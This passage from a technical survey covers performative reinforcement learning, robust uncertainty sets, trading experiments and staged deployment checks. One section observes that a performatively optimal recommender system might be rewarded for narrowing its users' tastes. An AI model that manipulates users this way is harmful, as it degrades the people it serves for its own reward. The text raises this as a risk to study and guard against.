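- A policy $\pi$ is performatively optimal if $V(\pi,\pi)\ge V(\pi',\pi')$ for every $\pi'$. No other policy does better once each is judged in its own environment.

A problem with one decision shows the difference. A fund chooses how heavily to use a trading pattern, from $x=0$ to $x=1$. Other traders learn the pattern and take a share $m$ of the profit per unit, and the fund's own costs grow with the square of its use. The payoff is

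$$x(1-m)-\frac{x^2}{2},\qquad m=0.8x\ \text{after deployment.}$$

The fund can choose $x$ in four ways. Training on historical data assumes $m=0$, so the payoff $x-x^2/2$ is largest at $x=1$. A robust builder who knows only that $m$ lies between 0 and 0.8 maximises the worst-case payoff, $0.2x-x^2/2$. A stable choice is the best reply to the $m$ it causes, so $x=1-m=1-0.8x$. The optimal choice maximises the payoff after substituting $m=0.8x$, which gives $x-1.3x^2$.

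| How the fund chooses | $x$ | $m$ it creates | Payoff it counts on | Payoff it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training at $m=0$ | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Worst case over $m$ from 0 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.148 |
| Performatively stable | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.385 | 0.308 | 0.192 | 0.192 |

At the optimum, the fund still has an incentive to trade more. If $m$ stayed at 0.308, the best reply would be $x=0.692$, but if the fund moved there, $m$ would rise to 0.554 and the payoff would fall to 0.07. To stay at the optimum, the fund must therefore not trade more, even though its own data seem to show that doing so would raise the payoff.

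Mandal and colleagues give an even smaller example with one state and two actions. If the policy takes action $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12-\epsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12+\epsilon\theta$ for $b$, so taking $a$ more often makes $b$ more valuable. Always taking $b$ is stable and yields $\tfrac12$ per step, while taking $a$ a quarter of the time yields $\tfrac12+\epsilon/8$. The difference is small here because $\epsilon$ is below one quarter, but it can be much larger. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that in the related field of performative prediction, where forecasts influence what they predict, a forecast can be perfectly accurate in the world it brings about and still score arbitrarily badly.

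### Repeated retraining

The usual way to look for a stable policy is to deploy one, collect data from the changed environment, find the best policy for that environment, and repeat. In the fund's problem, each round replaces $x$ with $1-0.8x$. Starting from $x=1$, the fund deploys 0.2, 0.84, 0.328, 0.738 and 0.410, and the distance from the stable value of 0.556 shrinks by a fifth each round.

If the other traders responded more strongly, with $m=1.2x$, the same procedure would never settle. Starting from $x=1$, $x$ would go to 0 because the pattern looks worthless, then back to 1 because nobody is exploiting it any more. The payoff would alternate between −0.7 and 0, although a stable choice at $x=0.455$ has a payoff of 0.103.

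Regularisation makes each reply less abrupt. If the fund subtracts an extra $\lambda x^2/2$ while training, its reply becomes $(1-m)/(1+\lambda)$, and retraining converges if the response strength is below $1+\lambda$. With a response of $1.2x$ and $\lambda=1$, the fund settles at 0.313, where the true payoff is 0.146. This is better than the unregularised stable choice because the penalty here discourages heavy use, as the market's response should. In other problems the penalty can push the policy the wrong way.

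The general theorem follows the same pattern. Mandal and colleagues penalise the squared length of the occupancy measure, the list of expected discounted visits to each state-action pair. Without a penalty, a tiny change in rewards can make the best policy jump from one action to another. Let $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ bound how much the rewards and the kernel change per unit change in the occupancy measure. Retraining then converges to a stable policy of the penalised problem if

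$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\epsilon_r+5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

For four states, $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon_r=0.01$ and a kernel that doesn't respond, $\lambda$ must exceed 19,200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 10, so a penalty of that size would leave almost no incentive to earn any of it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and much smaller penalties worked in experiments where one agent steered across a grid and others could override its moves. With $\lambda=1$, retraining failed to converge only when the others' responses were very abrupt. With a smoother response, it failed only when $\lambda$ was too small. Taking a small step towards the best reply, instead of adopting it fully, also led to a stable policy, but large steps diverged.

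*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the theorem to problems with too many states to list, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $D$ known features. The required penalty depends on $D$ instead of the number of states. But the result holds only if the transition probabilities' response to the policy stays within a fixed limit, which a larger $\lambda$ doesn't raise.

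Retraining also lets bad data from one round influence the environment of the next. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) let an attacker replace the rewards and next states in a share $\epsilon$ of the records. For each entry of the reward-related gradient used in training, their method discards the share $\epsilon$ of values farthest from the median and averages the rest. The learned policy's distance from a stable policy then contains a term proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so four times as much corruption doubles that part of the error. The proof assumes the same limits on the environment's response as before, as well as data on every state-action pair.

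They tested the method on an 8-by-8 grid where rewards fell in places the agent visited often. With 1 per cent of the records corrupted, ordinary retraining oscillated more as the false rewards grew, while the robust version hardly changed. Both got worse as the corrupted share increased. The method protects the agent against false records of the environment, which is different from protecting it against the environment's true response.

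### Why a fixed set becomes too wide

In the fund's problem, the worst-case choice earns 0.148, well above its guarantee of 0.02. The guarantee is low because the set has to include $m=0.8$, the response to $x=1$, even though the fund chooses $x=0.2$, which produces an $m$ of only 0.16. In general, a fixed set must cover the response to every policy under consideration, including policies that the worst-case criterion rejects.

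Shrinking the uncertainty set without restricting the policies is dangerous. Suppose the fund tries small positions up to $x=0.25$, observes values of $m$ up to 0.2, and uses the range from 0 to 0.2 as its uncertainty set. The robust choice is then $x=0.8$, with an apparent guarantee of 0.32. Deploying it raises $m$ to 0.64, and the fund loses 0.032. The set was accurate for every position in the trial, but the optimisation selected a larger position that pushed $m$ outside the set.

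Restricting the policies and the set together is safer. If the fund commits to $x\le0.5$, the set needs to cover only values of $m$ up to 0.4, and the worst-case choice guarantees 0.175. Repeating the calculation for different limits gives the best guarantee at a limit of 0.385, the performatively optimal choice. To do this, the fund needs to know how the largest response depends on the limit, but not how the traders respond to each smaller position.

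Another option is to put the uncertainty on the response. Let $m=kx$, with $k$ known only to lie between 0.5 and 1. The worst case is always $k=1$, so the worst value of $m$ is now $x$, which changes with the policy. The fund therefore maximises $x-1.5x^2$ and chooses $x=0.333$. This guarantees it 0.167, and at the true $k=0.8$ it earns 0.189, almost the optimum.

*Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (Cristian, Harsha et al., 2025) applies this approach to single decisions such as setting prices. The method keeps every model of how demand depends on price that fits the past data well, then chooses the price with the highest worst-case objective across these models. The paper proves that the set contains the best model with high probability and that it shrinks as data accumulate. The method needs past decisions that varied enough to distinguish the models, and it doesn't handle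 the sequences of states in an MDP. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani et al., 2025) points out that two-stage stochastic programming also has uncertainty sets that depend on the first decision.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, September 2026) most closely connects policy-dependent environments with worst-case sets. Earlier theorems required the environment to respond smoothly. Mandal allows sudden jumps, but assumes that every row of every kernel a policy can create lies within an $\ell_1$ distance $\epsilon_P$ of the matching row of one reference kernel, so the possible responses lie in an ordinary norm ball.

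One of the paper's examples shows that a robust policy need not be stable. In the simplest version, the agent chooses between two doors twice. In one environment the first door is safe both times, and in the other the second door is. A wrong choice ends all rewards, while an agent that chooses the safe door both times then earns 1 per step forever, which is worth 8.1 at $\gamma=0.9$. The environment becomes whichever of the two is worse for the deployed policy, so a policy's value in the environment it creates equals its robust value over the two environments.

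The best stationary policy picks a door at random each time, survives with probability one quarter and has a value of 2.03. It isn't stable, because once it is deployed one of the two doors is always safe, and an agent retrained on the data learns which one and switches to it. The environment then switches too, and from then on the agent never survives.

Mandal looks for stability in mixtures instead. The agent draws one policy at random from a list for each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. (Traders who learn the fund's average behaviour over many episodes would violate this assumption.) If stability only rules out gains from small changes to the policies, an algorithm can approach it without any limit on the response. The bound on the remaining gain is

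$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\ln A}{2T}}$$

after $T$ deployments. With four states, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, it takes about 14,000 deployments to reduce this bound to 1, a tenth of the highest possible value.

Ruling out gains from any other policy is harder. The guarantee then contains a term $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$ that doesn't shrink with more deployments. For $\epsilon_P=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.9$ this term is 180, but no policy can earn more than 10, so the guarantee rules nothing out. At this discount factor, it becomes informative only once $\epsilon_P$ falls to around 0.001. Mandal calls a permanent gap of this kind unavoidable, but the supporting theorem applies only to a limited number of trajectories, about 20 in a problem with 20 actions and $\epsilon_P=0.2$. More data can close the gap in that problem, because the agent's choice matters in only one state and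 the two kinds of stability coincide. The door example does prove a permanent gap, but for $\epsilon_P=0.2$ the proven minimum is only 0.02.

### Searching for the optimal policy

Retraining stops at the wrong policy because it holds the environment fixed while comparing policies. At the fund's stable choice of $x=0.556$, a slightly smaller $x$ seems to make no difference to earnings. The fund has to deploy other values of $x$ to see the benefit. It earns 0.175 at $x=0.5$ and 0.132 at $x=0.6$, so it should trade less.

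Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to a policy-dependent MDP:

1. From the current policy $\pi$, draw $N$ random directions $u_i$ that keep the action probabilities in each state summing to one.
2. Measure the values of $\pi+\delta u_i$ and $\pi-\delta u_i$, each in the environment it creates.
3. Estimate the slope by averaging $\bigl[V(\pi+\delta u_i)-V(\pi-\delta u_i)\bigr]u_i/2\delta$ and multiplying by $S(A-1)$, the number of independent directions.
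4. Move a small distance towards the policy that this slope favours most, while keeping every action's probability above a minimum.

The objective includes a bonus for random behaviour, with weight $\lambda$. A policy that no small change can improve is optimal if the environment responds smoothly, the agent visits every state often enough under all policies, and $\lambda$ is large relative to the response. The number of policy evaluations the method needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many.

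In their test, which had five states and four actions, the reward for an action equalled the policy's probability of choosing it. Retraining started from the uniform policy and never moved, because all actions earn the same reward when their probabilities are equal. Without the bonus, that policy has a value of 5 at $\gamma=0.95$, while always taking the same action has a value of 20. Chen and Huang's method found better policies, but the theorem doesn't explain why. By symmetry, the slope is zero at the uniform policy, so that policy would be optimal if the theorem's conditions held. The run used 802,000 policy evaluations, all calculated on a known model. At one trading day each, they would take more than 3,000 years.

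A model of the response can replace most of the trial deployments. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive the slope of a policy's value with respect to its parameters $\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Bigl[A_t\bigl(\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\nabla_\theta\ln P_{\pi_\theta}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\bigr)+\nabla_\theta r_{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

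Here $A_t$ is the advantage, which is how much better the action taken is than the policy's average in that state. Ordinary policy-gradient methods use the first gradient. The other two measure how the policy changes the transition probabilities and the rewards, and retraining leaves them out. In the fund's problem, the ordinary slope at $x=0.556$ is zero, while the full slope is −0.444.

On a grid, this method reached a value of about 18 after 1,000 iterations, while repeated retraining stayed near zero. The proven guarantee is much weaker than this result. For one family of environments, it allows a permanent shortfall of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is half the range of possible values when rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The bound for general smooth environments is even looser.

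Any method based on short trials has trouble when the environment responds slowly. Suppose $m$ moves only a tenth of the way towards its new level each day. Starting from the stable choice, a one-day trial of $x=0.5$ beats a one-day trial of $x=0.6$ by 0.004, whereas the eventual difference is 0.043. An algorithm by He and colleagues addresses this by adjusting to the latest data and anticipating how the long-run state of the environment will shift with the decision. It needs an estimate of that sensitivity but not a complete model of the response.

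### When changing the environment pays

When the objective counts a policy's effect on its environment, it also rewards the agent for causing that effect. This is harmless for the fund, which earns more by giving other traders less to exploit. But a recommender system might get more reward by making its users' tastes narrower and easier to satisfy. A performatively optimal policy would do this whenever that increased its reward, unless the reward accounted for the harm to users.

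A builder who retrains several times and keeps the version with the best measured return brings back the incentive to change the environment, even though each round of training treats the environment as given. Of the fund's first six deployments, the one at $x=0.410$ has the highest payoff, 0.191, because it keeps $m$ low, although it isn't the best reply to its own environment. The same selection among recommender systems would favour a version that had changed its users, even if no training step had rewarded that change. Selecting among robust policies by their results after deployment would also create this incentive, whereas training against a fixed uncertainty set doesn't, since the agent can't change the set.

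## Testing a robust policy

A robust value can be wrong even when the theory is right. The program may compute the wrong minimum, the deployed kernel may lie outside the set, or the environment may respond to the policy in a way that no fixed kernel describes. No single test catches all these errors, so it makes sense to start with quick tests that check the calculation and finish with more demanding ones that resemble deployment.

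### Four tests before deployment

The builder should first run the robust policy in the training environment, alongside one trained by the same algorithm with a radius of zero. The difference in return is what the robust policy loses if deployment matches training, such as the 0.95 that the coin loses in the three-state example. This test also catches programming errors. Most uncertainty sets contain the nominal kernel, so a policy's nominal return can't be lower than its robust value. The wrong sign in Ma and Huang's single-focus formula would show up here, because it gives a "worst case" of 10.57 when the nominal expectation is 10. The builder should also record how much the policy does, such as how many shares it trades or tasks it finishes, since an agent can sometimes get a respectable return by hardly acting.

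A sweep then changes the environment in steps, through the range that the set covers and beyond it. Kim and Sreenath scaled the mass, inertia, friction and motor torque of a simulated walking robot from 0.5 to 1.5 times their nominal values in steps of 0.1, while training had covered only 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the set, an average return clearly below the robust value means that the calculation is wrong. Outside it there is no guarantee, and the sweep shows whether performance declines gradually or drops sharply just outside the set. The steps have to be small because a larger shift isn't always harder. Kim and Sreenath's policy, for example, did better with inertia at 0.5 times its nominal value than at 0.6. Some shifts also test nothing, because they don't change how the robot moves. In this sweep, raising the friction coefficient above its nominal value did not change the frictional force.

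Testing for rare failures takes many episodes. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy crashes less than once in 100 episodes, the builder needs about 300 episodes without a crash.

Sweeping one parameter at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose a delivery robot normally stops within 1 metre and has 2 metres of room. Its stopping distance is proportional to its mass and the square of its speed, divided by the braking force. A 20 per cent increase in mass or speed lengthens the distance to 1.2 or 1.44 metres respectively, and a 20 per cent drop in braking force lengthens it to 1.25 metres, so the robot passes every sweep. If all three change together, it needs 2.16 metres and hits the obstacle. Herremans and colleagues tested pairs of simultaneous changes for this reason. They also took the parameters for one of their robots from earlier work, so that they couldn't pick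 ones that suited their method. Testing every combination can be impractical, since ten parameters at five values each give almost ten million.

To test a robust policy, the builder has to find the worst kernel in the uncertainty set. With a rectangular set, robust policy evaluation supplies that kernel, and simulating the policy under it should reproduce the robust value. With a neural network or a linked set, the search is only approximate. The builder freezes the policy, trains new adversaries against it from several starting points and keeps the lowest return found. The adversary from training is a poor substitute because the policy has already learned to perform well against it. A return well below the claimed robust value disproves the claim, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, since the search may have been too weak.

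All these tests use kernels that do not depend on the deployed policy, whereas in a closed-loop test the environment reacts to it. For trading, *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, by Zhang and Yu, proposes a market simulator built from agents that imitate traders. Imitation covers the traders' usual behaviour but not how they would respond once they noticed the new policy. Jafree, Jain and Firoozye come closer to modelling this response. In their simulated order book, high-frequency market makers learn by reinforcement learning, and the aim is to understand how such firms profit by trading with slower agents just before the price moves against those agents.

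A closed-loop test should let the other participants learn against the frozen policy until they stop improving, and only then measure the policy's return. Suppose the fund from the previous section makes full use of its trading pattern, and the other traders' share again moves a tenth of the remaining way to its final level each day. The fund's daily payoff starts at 0.50 and is still 0.17 after five days, but it turns negative on day ten and ends at −0.30. A one-week trial would therefore have shown a profit for a strategy that later loses money every day.

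### The elliptic trading experiment

The main evidence for elliptic sets is a trading experiment that Ma and Huang ran on Meta shares (META), Microsoft shares (MSFT) and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. They trained agents on minute-by-minute records from 9 May 2021 to 9 May 2022, in which prices did not react to the agents' orders. The test covered 9 June to 9 December 2022 and included market impact. A program filled each order from a reconstructed order book, as in the Amazon example in the first section.

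The test compared a momentum rule, which bets that recent price movements will continue, with three learning agents that had the same network and training algorithm. One agent was ordinary, one used an $\ell_1$ ball as its uncertainty set, and one used an elliptic set. The table gives their Sharpe ratios (average return divided by volatility) and, in brackets, the largest fall from a previous peak.

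| Strategy | META | MSFT | SPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule | −0.95 (4.2%) | 1.10 (5.3%) | 1.69 (3.2%) |
| Ordinary agent | 1.74 (11.3%) | −1.75 (16.9%) | −1.64 (11.9%) |
| Ball | −0.28 (13.4%) | −0.82 (11.2%) | 0.17 (6.4%) |
| Ellipse | 2.48 (9.9%) | 1.20 (10.1%) | 1.60 (5.8%) |

The elliptic agent beat both other learning agents on all three assets. The ball agent did better than the ordinary agent on MSFT and SPY but much worse on META. The momentum rule had the smallest falls throughout and a slightly better Sharpe ratio than the elliptic agent on SPY, although the paper's caption ranks the ellipse first in every case.

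With one test period and no error bars, these differences are hard to interpret. A Sharpe ratio measured over $T$ years has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 1.4 for half a year. The elliptic agent's 2.48 on META is therefore compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about −0.3 to 5.3. Comparisons between agents can be more precise, because both trade in the same market on the same days. If their daily returns had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9, which is still larger than the elliptic agent's lead of 0.74 over the ordinary agent on META. Its leads on MSFT and SPY are about 3. Leads of that size would be strong evidence at a correlation of 0.8, but if the returns were uncorrelated, they would be only about one and a half standard errors.

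The ball agent and the ordinary agent had almost the same objective, yet their Sharpe ratios differ by 2.0 on META, 0.9 on MSFT and 1.8 on SPY. The ball's radius was 0.0001, so the adversary could move a probability of at most 0.00005 between the three execution prices. Even if the worst price halved the agent's value, the penalty would add up to only about 0.25% of that value at the discount factor of 0.99. The most likely explanation for the different Sharpe ratios is that training the same agent twice can give very different results. Training each agent several times would show how much of the elliptic agent's lead is due to this variation.

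Ma and Huang chose the radius from five candidates between 0.00001 and 0.1, based on results in the training period. Since the training data contain no market impact, this procedure favors radii that have little effect. It also gave each robust method five attempts, whereas the ordinary agent has no radius to tune. A fair comparison would also train five ordinary agents and keep the best.

Market impact probably also mattered little in this test. The reported returns imply that each strategy started with 100,000 dollars. In the Amazon snapshot, an order of that size buys 446 shares at an average of 224.00 dollars, 5 cents above the best price. The environment charged every agent a transaction cost of 0.1 per cent, or 22 cents a share, and the training reward also penalised changes in position. If the order books for the tested assets were similar, even the ordinary agent had trained with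 a cost several times larger than the market impact it faced in the test.

It is also unclear which elliptic set was used, because the printed settings describe an empty set and give only one of its two foci. If the program applied the faulty $\ell_1$ formula with that focus and a second one at zero, each update would subtract about 45 per cent of the next state's value. Apart from a term for the differences between the three prices, this is equivalent to lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.54. A reward five minutes ahead would then have a weight of 5 per cent instead of 95. Giving later rewards less weight might help an agent that trades on noisy minute-by-minute prices, but the benefit would be unrelated to the direction of market impact. The code may well do something else. Training an ordinary agent with a discount factor of 0.54 would be an easy way to check.

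Even a correct elliptic set could protect against only part of the real effect, because the adversary changes only the current order's execution price, over three levels. The test's simulated impact also leaves out other traders' reactions. Ma and Huang acknowledge that a large enough order often triggers momentum strategies at other institutions, which makes the real impact larger than the simulated one. They did not test higher trading frequencies, where the impact of earlier orders matters more.

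### The trading-volume test

A second experiment isolates market impact better, because it compares each policy with itself. The agents divided their capital among five exchange-traded funds holding American shares, foreign shares, government bonds, gold and property. Ma and Huang raised the starting capital in steps to about 200 million dollars and measured

$$\text{gap}=\frac{|\text{final value with impact}-\text{final value without impact}|}{\text{initial capital}}.$$

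The ordinary agent's gap grew sharply with the amount of capital, while the elliptic agent's stayed small. The elliptic agent also earned more and remained profitable at the largest amount.

An agent can achieve a small gap just by trading little. One that never trades has a gap of zero, and one that trades half as much pays roughly half the impact or less, whatever uncertainty set it trained with. Suppose one agent turns 100 dollars into 120 without impact and 114 with it, and another turns 100 into 105 and 103. The second has the smaller gap, 0.02 against 0.06, but the first is better because it ends with more money even after impact. The elliptic agent's higher returns show that it did not just hold cash, but it may still have bought a good portfolio early and then traded little. Reporting the gap per dollar traded would show whether it reduced its impact by trading more cleverly or only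 by trading less.

The test included no ball agent, so it can't show that the set's direction was responsible. The largest orders are also the hardest to simulate. The Amazon snapshot shows 1,067 shares on offer across its five prices, worth about 239,000 dollars. The order books for large funds are much deeper, but filling an order worth many millions still depends on how quickly other traders post new offers, which has to be assumed in the simulator.

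The two experiments justify testing elliptic sets again, but they don't establish that giving the uncertainty set a direction improves trading. A convincing follow-up would compare the elliptic set with a ball that extends equally far from the nominal kernel, using several training runs and market periods. It would also include an ordinary agent that pays a fixed cost per share equal to the average impact, which is the simplest way to discourage large orders. An agent trained directly in the order-book simulator would show how much improvement was possible.

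### Comparisons across many algorithms

The RobustRLlib benchmark, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, compares 17 robust algorithms and six ordinary ones. None of the earlier benchmarks that they list evaluated more than four robust algorithms. The shifts include sensor noise, altered gravity, delays of a few milliseconds and a moved goal. Of the 273 settings, 220 change one physical or control factor at a time, at four levels of severity. Another 44 compare ways of introducing a shift, such as at random, through an adversary or gradually over time. The remaining nine include combinations.

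In the main comparison, 14 robust algorithms beat the ordinary ones by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest level of change and 5.1 at the most severe. A score of 0 usually represents a random policy, and 100 an expert or well-trained one. For the walking robots, gravity changed by 10 per cent at the mildest level and 40 per cent at the most severe. These averages mix the benefit of robustness with the quality of the underlying algorithms, so it is more informative to compare each robust method with the ordinary algorithm it extends. The brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

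| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average ordinary algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, modified learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
| Online, modified training environments | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
| Offline, modified learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Offline, modified data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |
| Offline, generated future trajectories | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |

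Online methods, which keep interacting with a simulator, clearly gained from robustness. For two of the three offline types, which learn from fixed records, the gain over the base algorithm could be zero. Two of the three methods behind the online result for modified learning rules trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for their base algorithm, so some of that gain may come from the extra training. Chen and colleagues kept the longer training because the methods' inventors had used it.

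The benchmark counts dynamics randomisation as a robust method, and a randomised agent called DR-SAC came first for changes in dynamics and for execution delays. Uncertainty sets over transition kernels are meant for such shifts in how the environment responds, so the benchmark doesn't show that worst-case methods beat randomised environments. On the walking robots, however, DR-SAC had the advantage of training on the same factors that the main test varied. Gravity, body shape and motor strength varied by up to 10 per cent in training and up to 40 per cent in the test. In Kim and Sreenath's quadrotor test, the quadrotor crashed less with their worst-case method than with randomised training. That method also trains on varied simulators, so the comparison supports adding a worst case to randomisation rather than replacing randomisation with one.

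There is even less evidence about the classical worst-case update. In the main comparison, only RFQI applies that update directly to a total variation set around the recorded transitions. It belongs to the offline type with the smallest gain over the average ordinary algorithm. The library has no matching base algorithm for RFQI, so the benchmark doesn't show how much the worst-case update itself adds. The radius was also very large, 0.3 or 0.5 depending on the task. An adversary that can move 30 per cent of the probability to the worst state at every step cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about three, so a weak result at that radius is little evidence about smaller sets.

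Combined shifts remain a serious problem for all these methods. Chen and colleagues tested their strongest online and offline robust algorithms with physical changes, noise and delays combined. Both fell below half their normal scores on a hopping robot and a pushing task.

Return also failed to reveal unsafe behaviour. On a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, a randomised agent succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes under altered conditions, the same as SPiDR, a method that penalises risky outcomes. But SPiDR stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84 per cent of episodes, while the randomised agent never did. The randomised agent's objective did not include that limit, so its violations aren't surprising, but a test that measured only success would have ranked the two equally.

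RoAd-RL, another benchmark from 2026, is narrower. Chen and colleagues say it concentrates on attacks that falsify an agent's observations and on defences that the user adds after training. Neither RoAd-RL's focus nor RobustRLlib's list of shifts includes other participants who gradually learn the agent's habits, so a trading agent or a recommender system needs a separate closed-loop test.

### Raising the scale in stages

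The real environment's response can be measured only in deployment, which should begin at a scale where mistakes do little harm. Existing measurements can provide a first check. For one robot task, Chen and colleagues used logs from the real machine to place its delay of 83 milliseconds and its command noise of 0.020 radians on their simulated test grid. Both fell at the second of four levels, so the tests had covered milder and harsher conditions than the real machine's. Anyone building an uncertainty set can do the same with any measured transition probabilities.

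After that, deployment can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a scale of action at which the worst plausible loss is acceptable.
2. Act at that scale and record the state, the action and the next state each time.
3. Compute a confidence interval for each quantity that the set limits.
4. Move to a larger scale if the intervals lie inside the set, stop if any lies entirely outside, and otherwise collect more data.

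A test can miss a violation of the uncertainty set, so the absence of an alarm is not enough reason to continue. Suppose the nominal probability of a price rise after a purchase is 0.25 and the set allows up to 0.35. If the true probability is 0.45, a test at the 5 per cent level has only about a 62 per cent chance of detecting the violation after 100 orders, and 89 per cent after 200. A trader who scaled up whenever 100 orders passed without an alarm would therefore often do so with a kernel outside the set. Showing that the probability is within the set also takes many orders. If the true probability is 0.30, about 230 orders give an even chance that the upper confidence limit falls below 0.35.

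Checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent checks at the 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one. A simple remedy is to set the error probability at 2.5 per cent for the first check and halve it for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent.

Prices also move for reasons unrelated to the agent. The trader can separate these movements from the agent's impact by tossing a coin before each planned order and postponing the order on tails. The difference in average price change between the two groups estimates the impact. If prices typically move by 10 cents in the following minute and the impact is 2 cents, 200 orders and 200 postponements reduce the standard error to 1 cent, just enough to detect the impact.

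How far to raise the scale depends on how the response grows with order size. Suppose orders for 500 shares shift 0.04 of probability from a price fall to a rise, and the uncertainty set allows a shift of up to 0.1. If the shift grows in proportion to the order, the set covers orders of up to 1,250 shares. Under the square-root law, it covers orders of up to 3,125. The smaller limit is the safer choice until the next stage produces data. Each stage must also last longer than other participants take to react, which could be several weeks for the fund that buys every morning.

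Robots and other systems with continuous states rarely visit exactly the same state twice, so counting transitions doesn't work. The builder can monitor prediction errors instead. If a radius was calibrated so that 99 per cent of trajectories stay within it, about two in 200 should exceed it, and six or more would do so by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. Herremans and colleagues use disagreement between several learned models to cut simulations short. Such disagreement can also be a sign that the agent has reached unfamiliar states, but it doesn't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

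When the observed transitions leave the uncertainty set, the guarantee no longer applies, and the agent should return to the last scale that passed or stop altogether. Widening the set and retraining produces a new policy, and the environment may respond differently to it, so testing has to restart from the first stage. Before starting, the builder should also plan how to stop. A trader with a large position has to sell it, which moves the price, and a walking robot can't simply switch off its motors mid-stride. The loss limit for every stage should therefore include the losses from stopping.

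### A checklist for reviewers

- Does the description define the uncertainty set completely enough to check whether a given kernel belongs to it? Ask for one perturbation inside the set and one just outside.
- Which data determined the radius, and could those data contain the shift that the set is meant to cover?
- Did the ordinary policy get as many training steps and tuning attempts as the robust one?
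- Is there a comparison with randomised training over the same parameters, and for a directional set, with a ball of the same reach?
- How many training runs and test periods lie behind each average, and did the policy that will be deployed go through the tests itself?
- Did the tests combine several shifts, and did a newly trained adversary look for returns below the claimed robust value?
- Do the results include activity and safety limits as well as return?
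- Did other participants have enough time to learn from the policy's behaviour?
- Which measurements will end the deployment, who has the authority to stop it, and what would stopping cost at full scale?
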